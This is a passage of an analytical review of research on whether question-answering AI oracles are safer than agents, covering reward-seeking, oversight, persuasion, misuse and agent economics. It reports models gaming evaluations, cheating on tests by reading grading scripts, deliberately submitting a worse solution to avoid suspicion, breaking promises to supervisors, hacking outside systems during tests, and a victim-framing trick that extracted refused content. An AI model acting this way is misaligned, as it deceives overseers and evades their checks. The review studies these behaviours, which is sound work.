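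Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct proofs gives it little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. If the result holds up, it is encouraging for the safety of oracles. But the final figure for the small model rests on nine replies out of 76, and two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of replies at the peak, though they agreed on 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut off each reply at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it answers. If the later versions reasoned for longer, the judges may have seen less of what those versions would have proposed.

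The model may also have stopped writing about such plans without losing the ability to produce them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that made a chosen piece of text more or less likely before reinforcement learning began, which changed how often the training succeeded. If reinforcement learning acts largely on behavior learned in predictive training, changing the reward might bring back an imitated habit.

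#### Noticing the test

The evidence from OpenAI's o3 is less reassuring. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. As the reinforcement learning progressed, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The reinforcement learning included no alignment tests.

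Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the rise in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. The model never wrote that it was in an alignment test when it was taking tests of ordinary ability, so it wasn't making that remark everywhere. But in both ability and alignment tests, it increasingly wrote about how somebody might grade or monitor it. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because in one test the share of samples with such remarks rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

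Incentives affected how often the model mentioned evaluation. In one test, the model learned that a score above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it, and its remarks about evaluation became more common during training. The researchers saw no such increase when they reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

A model can notice that it is being tested without having a goal, just as a student can know that an exam has begun without wanting to cheat. Goal-directedness depends on whether the model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. In another test, the model had the chance to hide power-seeking answers from a safety board. Its rate of misconduct ended up close to where it had started, even though it wrote much more about oversight.

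#### Changing what the model believes its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested o3 for reward-seeking. A model seeking a high score behaves exactly like a model trying to help, as long as the grader rewards help. To distinguish the two, the researchers wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook pages, and trained two copies of the same model on different sets of them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

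Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool. These were the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

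The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents. It became honest mainly when it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar change in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Choices with no moral content showed the same trend. For example, programmers can build a list with a loop or a more compact expression, and either is fine. When the documents described the grader as preferring one option and users or OpenAI's leadership as preferring the other, the model chose the grader's preferred option more often as reinforcement learning went on. Its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little, so it hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

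To check the method, the researchers trained copies of another model to please a known party, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also tried it on a model that others had trained to cheat on tests. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points on the choice between loops and compact expressions, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

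This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like a goal. The late version's behaviour changed when its beliefs about what would earn a reward changed, whereas a fixed habit of lying or honesty would have stayed the same. But the researchers used coding tasks with tools, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training a model to reason from the effect of training it to act. The versions tested also had no safety training and were never used by the public.

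In a test where o3 could falsify logs, later training reduced the share of cases with reasoning about graders or oversight from 54.9 per cent late in reinforcement learning to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and reduced misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI's post leaves open whether the model in the log test had learned to be honest or only to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. The improvement may also be temporary. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the researchers as saying that reasoning about reward increased again when they gave safety-trained models more capabilities training.

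The danger of such a goal in an oracle depends on how far into the future the goal extends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model whose goal is a high reward on its current task from one whose goal is to have its developers deploy it, whatever reward it gets. An oracle that aimed only for the current reward might tell a minister what she wanted to hear about her economic plan, while one that aimed to stay in use would also have a reason to make her ministry depend on it. Neither would be weakly aligned, and the experiments on o3 don't establish which is closer to what its training produced.

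### Long tasks with tools

A model with tools can search for the code or answers used to grade it. Versions of o3 from the same run opened grading scripts, or searched for them, in up to a third of the samples in some tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests contained, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

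In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three organisations during tests. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. These systems had tools and were trained to complete tasks, so the incidents are evidence about agents and only indirectly about oracles.

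The indirect evidence is still somewhat relevant, because the same model may also run a chatbot. If it acquired the goal of scoring well while working as an agent, it could pursue that goal as a chatbot by writing whatever it predicts will score well.

We can't tell from these cases how much the long tasks themselves contributed. The models that cheated were more capable than earlier ones, had gone through more reinforcement learning of every kind, and had more opportunities to cheat. To isolate the effect of task length, researchers would have to vary it and keep everything else the same.

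### Testing an oracle against an agent

In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same predictor, one to answer questions and the other to complete tasks, until both scored equally well on problems either could attempt. They would then give both copies the same tools and the same chances to resist shutdown or deceive a supervisor. If only the task-trained copy took those chances, its training would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause might be the ability they share or what they learned from human writing.

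The Qwen3 and OLMo-3 experiments come closest, because they compare versions of the same model. But the versions differ in ability as well as in training, and the models were only asked what they would do, without being able to do it. In the experiments on o3, the model could act, but there was no counterpart trained only to answer.

The evidence on resisting shutdown has a similar gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the experimental case that shutting down advanced AI will prove catastrophically difficult needs substantially more evidence. It also argues that the theoretical case, which starts from the idea that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, needs further assumptions. Examples of models resisting shutdown in staged tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it will make shutdown catastrophically difficult.

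Nobody has tested a superhuman oracle, because none exists. Even if one did, its behaviour alone might not show whether it had goals. An oracle that answered honestly because it had no stake in the outcome would pass the usual tests, but so would one that did so because it expected a grader to check. Højmark and colleagues could tell such models apart by using planted documents to give them false beliefs about the grader, but that works only if the model believes the documents.

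## Whether people can check the answers and use them safely

Even an oracle with no hidden goals makes mistakes, and its users have to notice them. The earlier comparison of an oracle with an agent assumed that reviewers catch nine errors in ten. Experiments with doctors and programmers suggest the real share can be much lower, especially when a wrong answer comes with what looks like good evidence.

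### Errors that doctors and programmers miss

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and they could change their own. Their share of correct answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

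The average doesn't show how the doctors did when the system was wrong, but this can be calculated from the paper's counts. The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the doctors were right 48 times before they saw its answer and only 31 times, or about a third, afterwards. If they had copied the system every time, they would have scored 87.5 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials that similarly found that AI often helps doctors, but that doctors with AI don't reliably do better than the AI alone.

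When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the system. If at least one did, the doctor kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference. But a source that seems to support the system can evidently lead a doctor to give up a right answer.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

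Some studies seem much more reassuring, but their figures are shares of all cases, including those in which the AI's advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations, but the system was wrong in just 120 of 5,264, so it could rarely mislead anyone. By the same measure, the dermatology doctors also look safe, because they dropped a right answer in only 23 of 736 decisions.

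*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes in real clinics and found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't measure what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks didn't reveal. People readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects, while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. An oracle's most dangerous errors would probably also be ones that the checks don't reveal.

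The evidence for law is thinner. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) mentions court cases that chatbots invented and cites Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents. Because the database lists only errors that came to light, it doesn't show what share of errors lawyers catch.

### Why checking gets worse as the system improves

Reviewers of a highly accurate system spend nearly all their time confirming that nothing is wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it costs to keep people doing this. Suppose the effort of reading an answer carefully is worth £1 to a reviewer, and her employer pays her for each error she finds. If she catches every error, she needs £10 per error to cover her effort when one answer in ten is wrong, and £1,000 when one in a thousand is.

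In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had earlier built a model in which people try less hard as their AI improves. He tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, some recruiters had an AI that was 75, 85 or about 99 per cent accurate, and others had none. Recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended.

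Better pay would not solve everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can take more work to verify. People can also get out of the habit of checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who checked an AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be "doing a good job". Skills also fade with disuse, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. The European Union's AI law requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but reviewers who rarely find errors may lose that competence.

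A more accurate system can still be worth having if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, but it may make users only slightly safer. Suppose its error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. Users would then act on seven wrong answers in every thousand instead of ten, even though the system makes only a tenth as many errors. This assumes that the errors are accidental. An oracle with a goal could give good answers until its reviewers relaxed, then give answers that served its goal.

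Nobody has found a reliable remedy for over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. Better displays may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

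### What text alone can do to opinions

Reviewers may also have to resist a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations.

In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a neutral chat about something else:

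| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

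In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how much people's views shifted, apparently whether or not the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt lied to.

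When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline may not help much if a minister has already signed the plan.

These experiments show that a system whose only output is text has a powerful way to act on the world. They don't show that an honest oracle would push its users towards anything, because the AI was instructed to persuade. An oracle would have room for 37 claims in a 400-page economic plan, but not in an answer that is a single probability. The experiments also tested opinions on public policy, and specialists who can look up the facts may be harder to persuade.

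#### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience protects people against wrong answers. Participants answered hard questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. One version always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one.

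When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the misleading one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the misleading one 48 per cent. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

People can learn to distrust a bad oracle if they soon find out when its answers are wrong. They would find out quickly if it gave them the wrong prime factors of a number, but not if it gave them a bad ten-year economic plan.

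### Honest answers to dangerous questions

Catching errors doesn't help when the answer is correct and the person asking wants to hurt somebody. Weak alignment requires truthful answers, and a truthful answer to a question about making a weapon may be more dangerous than a false one. The danger depends partly on how much written advice helps someone with no practical experience.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants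 how to do the tasks.

The main test was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence of an effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group.

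After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. People with AI also tended to get through more steps of a task, even when they didn't finish it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling laboratory equipment is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

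The trial is good evidence that chatbots in 2025 did not turn novices into experts, but it does not rule out a moderate effect, because too few people finished. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors and users are becoming more skilled. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some of their most advanced models only to approved users at first (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*). No comparable laboratory trial has tested those models with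 novices.

### Advice that attackers can read too

Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently clever oracle could help people defend themselves without also helping attackers. They begin with a small example in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a co-worker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to be the likely victim and asked which tactics to expect, the model listed them, so an attacker could get the list by making the same claim.

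Perhaps a better oracle could find advice that is useful only for defence. The paper studies this with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a warehouse has two gates and one guard. An unguarded break-in costs the owner £3,000 at the north gate and £1,000 at the south gate. If the guard stands at the north gate with probability *p*, the average loss is 3,000(1 − *p*) when the thief tries the north gate and 1,000*p* when he tries the south. These are equal when *p* is three quarters, and the owner then loses an average of £750 a night whichever gate the thief tries.

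A thief who reads this advice can work out his own best plan. If he tries the north gate with probability *q*, he gets 1,000(1 − *q*) on average when the guard is at the north gate and 3,000*q* when the guard is at the south. Setting these equal gives *q* = ¼. He then averages £750 a night, however the owner places the guard.

With two gates, anyone can do these sums. With a vast number of options, the defender may be unable to find her best plan without an oracle. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in nearly all zero-sum games, anyone who has the defender's best plan can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is a much easier problem. An oracle therefore can't do all of the following:

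- always tell the defender enough to find her best plan
- leave the attacker unable to find his in at least one game
- give both of them the same advice because it can't tell them apart.

The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and can solve linear equations. It also assumes that the defender has no secret key that would let her alone read the advice.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the warehouse example, an owner who follows the advice loses no more if the thief has read it too. The thief gains against owners who haven't asked the oracle or don't follow its advice. The theorem also rules out only perfect help, and doesn't establish how much protection a slightly less helpful oracle would have to give up.

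An oracle that reveals facts about the situation rather than complete plans can sometimes favour the defender, even when its answers are public. In one of the paper's games, two of four equally likely facts let the defender win if revealed, and the other two let the attacker win. If the oracle reveals everything, each side has an even chance. If it reveals only the facts that help the defender, her chance rises to 75 per cent and the attacker gets nothing he can use.

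In another example, the oracle tries to deter attacks by revealing that a defender is strong whenever this is true. The attacker then concludes that any defender the oracle says nothing about must be weak, and attacks her harder. Averaged over strong and weak defenders, the result is worse than having no oracle. The oracle could avoid this if a rule bound it to stay silent whether the defender was strong or weak.

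### Which safeguards need more alignment

Restricting access to defenders is the simplest way around the theorem, because people then decide whom to trust and the oracle doesn't have to distinguish defenders from attackers. But those people may choose badly, and a small group with sole access to a powerful oracle could misuse it.

An oracle might instead ask questions that a real victim could answer easily, such as what the co-worker has already done. But an attacker can make up a story, so the oracle would have to judge whether people are honest and what they intend. That is much more than reporting facts, and its makers would have to trust its judgement of people.

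Refusals also require someone to decide what counts as harm. Mattsson and colleagues object that making an oracle less helpful to attackers already requires some success in aligning it with human values. Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because its predictor only estimates the chance of harm, while people write the rule for refusing, which contains the values. The predictor therefore needs only weak alignment. But a refusal based on the question alone also turns away people who ask it for honest reasons.

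Another option is to give everyone less precise advice. The oracle then does not have to judge the user, but it is less useful to honest people, and companies have commercial reasons not to do this. If the oracle hid that it was holding back, it would also no longer be truthful.

Formal proofs help guard against errors and persuasion in a system's answers, but they don't prevent misuse, because an attacker can use a proven answer just as well. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up right answers even with real sources in front of them, which shows the danger of accepting something that only resembles a proof.

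#### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could check answers that come without proofs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes. The smallest model at low effort accepted 78 per cent.

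Such a reviewer is still useful. About 17 per cent of the changes to Django that pass the usual tests are wrong. In the experiment, reviewers accepted an average of 45 per cent of the wrong changes and rejected 9 per cent of the correct ones. A reviewer with those rates would reduce the share of wrong changes among those accepted to about 9 per cent. The figures warrant caution because two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review, and because the original request for 32 of the 55 wrong changes may not have required what the stricter test checked.

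The agents that wrote this code weren't trying to deceive anyone. If an oracle were trying to, a checker that shared its goal or blind spots could approve the answers that people most need it to reject. When people can't check an answer themselves, they would need good reason to believe that the checker was honest, so the checker would have to be weakly aligned even if the oracle wasn't.

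## Whether customers pay for answers or for actions

Checking an AI's work costs money, whether a person or another model does it. A company can avoid that cost by letting an agent act without approval, and Gwern expects competition to push companies to do this. Figures from 2025 and 2026 allow a first test of his forecast, and of the forecast that answering systems will sell first. But most of these figures were collected for other purposes, and their categories often mix answers with actions.

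### Requests that sound like actions

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a language model to classify a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI supplied the data. About 49 per cent of messages were "asking", 40 per cent "doing" and 11 per cent "expressing". Under the researchers' definitions, reproduced in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, a message is "asking" if the user wants information to help with a decision, and "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task.

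Most of this "doing" is still answering. A request to make an email more formal counts as doing, but ChatGPT only returns the new text and the user decides whether to send it. At work, doing made up 56 per cent of messages, and writing was the most common use. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that two thirds of writing requests were to change text the user had supplied. Programming, the field where agents have spread fastest, accounted for only 4.2 per cent of messages, as Gizmodo reported.

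Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's economic value comes from supporting decisions, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge. That is close to what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, and it supports the forecast that answering systems would find customers first. The study doesn't test whether agents will displace answering systems. Its sample leaves out business accounts and ends in June 2025, when agents were new. It also counts messages, so twenty questions about a recipe count for more than one instruction that takes an agent all day to carry out.

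### The same job in a chat window and in an agent

Anthropic publishes more recent figures about its own model, Claude. It classes a conversation as "automation" if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as "augmentation" if the user works through it with Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows a slight rise in augmentation in the Claude chat app. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts augmentation's share of conversations at 52 per cent in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026.

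Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more to it than chat app users do. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of these businesses' uses as automation, against about 50 per cent in the chat app. The business figure had fallen sharply by February 2026, but this may not mean that businesses were delegating less, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become a large part of the business traffic. Claude Code splits each job into many small requests, which Anthropic's software classifies separately.

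These categories don't separate answers from actions either. A request to translate a document counts as automation, although Claude only returns a translation. The shift of programming work between products is better evidence. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of tasks related to computing and mathematics fell by 18 per cent in the chat app and rose by 14 per cent among the business connections, which include Claude Code. Anthropic describes this as coding migrating out of chat. It is the clearest sign in the usage data of an agent displacing an answering system, though computing and mathematics tasks still made up 35 per cent of chat conversations.

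Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Software rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

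The gap shrank to 0.26 points but didn't disappear when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-sized version of Claude. So the product around a model affects how much people let it decide, as the account of scaffolds predicts. The real difference between answering and acting may be larger, because Anthropic grouped Cowork with chat, even though Cowork can also carry out long tasks by itself.

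In chat and Cowork, the most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). But in work-related conversations, a typical explanation used only about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many as the median, or at least 15 times as many as an explanation. The outputs that people delegated most also tended to use the most tokens.

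Businesses that connect Claude to their software pay by the token, so a few delegated jobs can bring in more money than many questions. Delegated work may therefore earn more than answers even if more conversations are about getting answers. Anthropic says Claude Code use averages 20 hours a week per user, which also suggests this. These are all a company's claims about its own products, and outsiders can't check the underlying conversations.

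### What companies buy and what they earn

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, asking about chatbots and agents separately. It defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said their organisations had moved beyond trials and were scaling chatbots across the business. About 20 per cent said the same of agents, and a similar share said it of coding agents. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots still led agents by more than two to one, as the "answers first" forecast would suggest.

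Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share whose organisations were scaling agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2026. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22 per cent. Large companies have lawyers and IT departments, so they might have been slower if worries about access and blame were the main obstacle. They may have moved faster because they have engineers to set agents up and more work to spread the cost over.

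Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Much of that work is fast and easy to undo, which fits the argument that customers will adopt agents first where mistakes do the least harm.

The survey's profit figures give less support to the forecast that agents will win. In both 2025 and 2026, about 37 per cent of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, even though it had become much more common for large organisations to scale their use of agents.

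This is only weak evidence that agents are unprofitable. The question covered every kind of AI, so the answers don't show how much of the earnings came from chatbots and how much from agents. A company whose gain grew from 1 per cent of earnings to 4 per cent would also have answered yes both times. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its impact significant stayed at about 6 per cent. If agents had already brought many companies large profits, that share should have grown.

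Profits may also lag behind adoption. In interviews for *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 of Anthropic's business customers told the company's economists that the most valuable uses often required them to reorganise jobs and workplaces. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a dental office that replaced voicemail with an agent for late-night calls. No employee was awake to act on a chatbot's advice, so an agent was the only kind of AI that could help. The economists chose a varied group of companies that already paid for Claude, so the interviews don't show how common such cases are.

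#### One company's bill

Sales figures would show more directly what customers value, but none of these surveys and usage reports splits OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue between coding agents and chat subscriptions. Any split would also be somewhat arbitrary where one subscription covers both.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that gave its developers AI coding tools without a spending limit. In July 2025 the company spent $42 on Claude Code for each developer who submitted code that month. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer, or more than $10,000 a year at that rate.

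The number of code changes per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, so the company was paying more than ten times as much for each change. The company clearly valued the agent, but with no limit on spending, its developers had little reason to ask whether each extra dollar was worthwhile. By contrast, about 20 per cent of the respondents to the McKinsey survey said that running costs had constrained their use of AI.

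### When reviewers can't keep up

The same company provides the most detailed test so far of Gwern's claim that human reviewers will become a bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of changes they got into its software. Developers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. The chief technology officer and his colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

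The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

Across the company, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with the researchers' percentages gives roughly these numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

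| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code, but the number of changes that no person reviewed had grown ninefold. The median reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment, and still commented on only about three a month. AI review expanded to make up the difference, from 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests over the period, and the company began to approve some changes automatically.

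This is largely what Gwern's argument predicts. Once writing code became fast, human review slowed the work down, and the company removed people from part of the process. The case also suggests that a company can gradually hand control to AI without ever deciding to, because each approval without a comment saves someone a little time.

The obvious measures of quality didn't get worse. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. The researchers regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry.

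Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a rule that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers in the debate insist that a person should remain accountable at every step.

Anthropic found a similar shortage of attention among its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent around 80 per cent of each session waiting for a person.

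Without any waiting, those sessions could finish up to five times sooner. The company would gain less than that, since an idle agent costs little while its user does something else. But the waiting still gives employees a reason to approve work quickly, or to let agents continue without approval. These are again Anthropic's figures about itself, and it sells the agents.

### More code, but not much more software

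Faster coding is valuable only if it leads to software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They come close to comparing a tool with agents, because they estimate the effects of three kinds of AI separately. Autocomplete suggests code that the programmer can accept or ignore. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and return when they have finished it.

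The researchers measured coding activity by counting "commits", the bundles of changes that programmers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180 per cent. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that a programmer can now do in minutes what used to take a day. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent.

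Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent and interactive agents raised them by 20 per cent. Those two effects account for nearly all of the 30 per cent increase, so autonomous agents seem to have added little. The results support Gwern's view that agents outperform tools, but their advantage is far smaller in finished software than in code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with new human work. The result depends on how easily one can replace the other, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work. The researchers estimate a value of 0.25. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, this means that output is

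(½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the amount of code coming in and *h* is the human work. Suppose both start at 1. If *x* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If *x* rises without limit, output still rises by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind as long as the human work stays fixed.

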